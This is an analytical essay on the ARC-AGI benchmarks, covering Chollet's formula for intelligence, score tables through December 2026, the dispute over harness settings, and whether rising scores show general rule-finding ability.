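Chollet's paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which introduced ARC, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills at unknown tasks. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* puts the question as "how quickly can you learn new skills?" Intelligence in this sense differs from skill. A chess program may beat every human player because its developers built in knowledge of the game or gave it millions of games to learn from.

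For a system and a range of tasks, Chollet's formula is, in slightly simplified notation,

intelligence = average over tasks of *ω* × *θ* × Σ *p*(*C*) × *GD* / (*P* + *E*).

The terms are:

- *ω*, how much value we place on the task
- *θ*, the level of skill that counts as good enough
- *C*, a curriculum, meaning a series of training situations that brings the system to that level, and *p*(*C*), its probability; the sum runs over all such curricula
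- *GD*, generalisation difficulty, or how far the solution goes beyond what the training examples and the system's initial knowledge supply
- *P*, priors, or how much of the solution the system knew at the start
- *E*, experience, or how much of it the system got from the training data.

The last three are shares of a description length. Let *L*(*S*) be the length of the shortest program that solves the task well enough, and *L*(*S* | *X*) the length still needed by someone who already has *X*. Then

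*P* = [*L*(*S*) − *L*(*S* | initial system)] / *L*(*S*),

*GD* = *L*(*S* | initial system, shortest rule that fits the training examples) / *L*(*S*).

*E* adds up, over the training steps, how much the new data shorten the program still to be found, again divided by *L*(*S*).

Suppose the touching rule is the solution to the red-square puzzle, and two solvers both find it. The rule takes 10 bits to specify for the solver that starts with no concept of touching, but only 6 for the one that has the concept built in. The examples supply 2 bits to each solver, and the three-cell rule, the shortest that fits the examples, doesn't help either of them.

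| | *P* | *E* | *GD* | *GD* / (*P* + *E*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without "touching" | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| With "touching" | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |

Both solvers draw the same grid, but the first one's success counts for five times as much because it started with less.

Under Chollet's formula, solving a puzzle adds nothing to the score if the shortest rule that fits the examples also gives the right output for the new input, because *GD* is then 0. Yet Hernández-Orallo wanted to keep this kind of item. Chollet's formula concerns tasks in which new situations differ from the training examples in ways that the simplest rule for those examples misses, and many ARC puzzles may not be like that.

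ARC relies on assumptions instead of calculating these quantities, which, like Solomonoff's prior, no program can calculate exactly. Solvers are supposed to need only core knowledge, which would make their priors comparable. They get only a few examples, which limits their experience. The final test uses hidden puzzles, so neither the system nor its developers can prepare for particular rules. If these assumptions hold, the share of puzzles solved is a rough guide to efficiency. If a developer has trained a system on a million similar puzzles, *P* is much larger and the same score indicates less intelligence.

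### Scores up to December 2026

Chollet wrote that language models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 took four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o, before OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7% (quoted in Willison, 2024). In March 2025, ARC Prize's president Greg Kamradt introduced ARC-AGI-2, on which language models without extended reasoning scored 0% (quoted in Willison, 2025). The recent model scores in the table come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

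| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 | 75.7% | |
| December 2024 | o3 with 172 times the computing | 87.5% | |
| March 2025 | Reasoning models | | under 10% |
| December 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | | 24.03% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| December 2026 | Fields Model, competition winner | | 91.25% |

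The competition entries are in some ways more impressive, because they ran on modest hardware without internet access. The winning score rose by 67 points in one year.

A score on ARC-AGI-3 isn't the share of games a system wins. The metric, Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with a baseline from people playing for the first time. When the games came out, ARC Prize Foundation's formula for a level was

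level score = (baseline actions / system's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.

If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A level the system doesn't complete scores 0, and later levels count for more. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that a total of 100% means completing every level of every game at least as efficiently as the baseline.

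ARC-AGI-3's baseline at launch was the second-best person on each level, not an average player. OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average human tester would score 48%, which is about the score of someone who always took 1.44 times the baseline number of actions. The frequent statement that people solve 100% of the games means that at least one person solved each game, so that figure isn't directly comparable to a model's score.

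The best verified score in March 2026 was 0.51%. Later scores depend on whether the model ran in ARC Prize's standard harness or in a "provider adapter", which preserves hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
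| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The separate offline competition had a lower winning score, 72.56% by Tufa Labs, and its $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed, according to Faisal.

### From a high score to a general ability

The scores invite the conclusion that these systems have a general ability to find hidden rules. The argument for it needs several premises besides the scores:

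- the puzzles were new to the system
- a system can't score well without finding the rules
- the credit belongs to the model, and not to its harness or to the money spent
- ARC's rules are a fair sample of hidden rules in general.

#### Whether the puzzles were new

Chollet and colleagues describe ARC's private set as "theoretically free from leakage", and they report leading scores only on private and semi-private puzzles. Memorised answers therefore can't easily explain high scores. But a model can also overfit to a type of puzzle, which Chollet and colleagues call knowledge-dependent overfitting. As evidence, they cite a test in which Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC or of colours. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, ARC's own colours for those numbers, so its training had evidently included a good deal of ARC material. It had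 probably learned what kinds of rules to expect, though the test doesn't show that it had learned the answers.

People's scores can rise in a similar way. James Flynn found in 1987 that Dutch conscripts' scores on a version of Raven's test had risen by the equivalent of 20 IQ points between 1952 and 1982. He doubted that intelligence had risen that much, and one common explanation is that schools and modern life had given later conscripts more practice in abstract classification.

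Models rarely passed all five tests of the same rule on Beger and colleagues' 50 new puzzles, which also suggests that familiarity matters, although most of those models ran at low effort. ARC-AGI-3 limits the advantage of familiarity somewhat because its hidden games have their own mechanisms. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so a public score is a poor guide to performance elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private games. It could not have done this by recalling the public games, but general practice with games of this type may have helped.

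#### Scoring well without the rule

A model can reach the right answer using an unintended rule, as some did on ConceptARC. Some tests also have flaws that let a system answer correctly without using the rules. RAVEN, a large set of computer-made matrices published in 2019, produced its wrong options by changing single features of the right one, so the right answer tended to have the most common shape, size and colour among the eight options. Sheng Hu and colleagues showed in 2021 that networks could often pick it without seeing the matrix. Earlier, in 2003, Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a small program that scored close to the human average on several IQ tests, though nobody concluded that it was as intelligent as an average person.

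The preview games for ARC-AGI-3 allowed another shortcut. In 2025 Evgenii Rudakov, Jonathan Shock and Benjamin Cowley built a system that kept a map of the screens it had seen and systematically tried actions it had not yet taken. It had no training and did not infer the rules of any game, but it typically solved 30 of the 52 levels and came third in the preview competition. This method works when a game has few enough states to explore.

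The launch version of ARC-AGI-3 makes this much harder, because a score close to 100% allows hardly any wasted actions. A system that tried everything would finish some levels but score almost nothing for them. On the grid puzzles, drawing a whole grid correctly by luck is very unlikely, but a narrow system can do fairly well. Faisal reports that a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. A score of that size is therefore weak evidence of general ability.

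#### The harness dispute

After GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI examined the model's games and blamed much of the result on the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from past moves and brief notes. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argued that these settings matched how it trained its models and how customers used them.

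ARC Prize defended its standard harness as a way to compare companies' models fairly. Chollet replied, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that general settings were acceptable if they were available to every customer and the company clearly reported them and their cost, but that harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format were not. He granted that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue".

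The distinction fits his definition of intelligence. Software written for ARC-AGI-3 contains its developers' knowledge of the games, which counts as priors under that definition, while a general way of remembering one's own reasoning contains no such knowledge. A person who forgot every thought after each move would also play badly.

Careless comparisons made the dispute worse. The Decoder's headline compares OpenAI's 38.3%, from the public games, with Opus 5's 30.2%, which ARC Prize measured on hidden games. In September, many reports contrasted GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the first figure came from the adapter and the second from the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage made this comparison. It also reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none,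 34 points more than in the standard harness at maximum effort.

However, the harness cannot fully explain the higher scores. With similar help with memory, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, and Astra later scored 99.9% on the semi-private ones. The best score under the standard harness also rose from 7.8% in early July to 81.2% in November. The models clearly improved at something. Memory explains much of the gap between a model's two scores, but preserving a model's reasoning helps only if that reasoning is useful.

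Claims about specially built systems need more care. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system AVO raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. The 30% matches the score ARC Prize measured on hidden games, so the 30% and the 100% may come from different games. Zeng and colleagues got their 99% on the public games by running one model, running a second on any game where the first scored below 80, and keeping the better result. This is a reasonable way to show what a harness can achieve, but people would also score higher if they could replay their worst games.

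#### The cost of a solution

A system that can try enough programs may solve a puzzle through sheer quantity. This was a serious worry about o3, whose extra 12 points on ARC-AGI-1 took 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* therefore plots scores against cost, on the grounds that intelligence includes solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources". Chollet's 2019 formula counts information rather than money or computing, so a system could be efficient by one measure and wasteful by the other.

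Falling costs have weakened the brute-force objection. In its high-compute setting, o3 cost about $4,500 per puzzle, while a year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for $11.64. ARC Prize puts NVARC's winning entry at $0.20 per puzzle. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra's better results also cost less, whereas with brute force they would cost more. ARC Prize reports that in the standard harness, the model scored 38.6% for $48,090 at medium effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort, which cost less because more thought led to fewer actions.

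#### Whether ARC's rules are typical

The hardest premise to support is that a high ARC score predicts success at finding other kinds of rules. An ARC rule always exists, has no exceptions, applies to a small grid, and was written by a person who expected others to find it. Semmelweis had none of these assurances when he looked for the cause of childbed fever. For people, psychologists can partly justify such a prediction with correlations, since someone who does well on Raven's test tends to do well on other reasoning tests. Machines need not show the same correlations, so the premise has to be checked separately for each kind of system.

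### A new test after each success

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported Chollet's view that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). Within six months a model had scored 99.9%, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates" the benchmark. ARC Prize is now developing ARC-AGI-4 for release in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it targets the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones.

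Introducing a new version of ARC-AGI once AI has mastered the earlier ones can look like moving the goalposts. ARC-AGI-1 was supposed to separate learning from memorisation. After language models and the software around them had mastered the first two versions, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described the third as a measure of the "next open gap", acting in unfamiliar environments. If the makers respond to every success by saying that the important ability lies elsewhere, no result could ever count against them. The low starting scores also partly reflect selection, because designers who look for tasks that current AI can't do will find some, however capable AI is in general.

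ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and says the series measures the "residual gap" between this and current AI. On that view, failing one test shows that a system lacks general intelligence, while passing it removes only one reason for doubt. ARC Prize can therefore reasonably add a test without changing its definition, just as doctors can order a second test after the first finds nothing wrong without changing their idea of health. Kamradt's argument for easy tasks supports this view. Most benchmarks pose problems for experts, and a system can do well on those while failing at something most people find simple. A series of easy tests shows where systems fail, and sometimes how quickly those failures disappear.

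The defence holds only if the series of tests could end, and in December 2024 Chollet described when it would. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can make tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. AI could meet this condition, so the succession of tests doesn't make his position unfalsifiable. But ARC-AGI-4 may not fit the condition, because inventing a new idea is hard for most people too. If ordinary people can't do the tasks easily, a low score for AI would no longer show the kind of gap that the earlier tests were designed to find.
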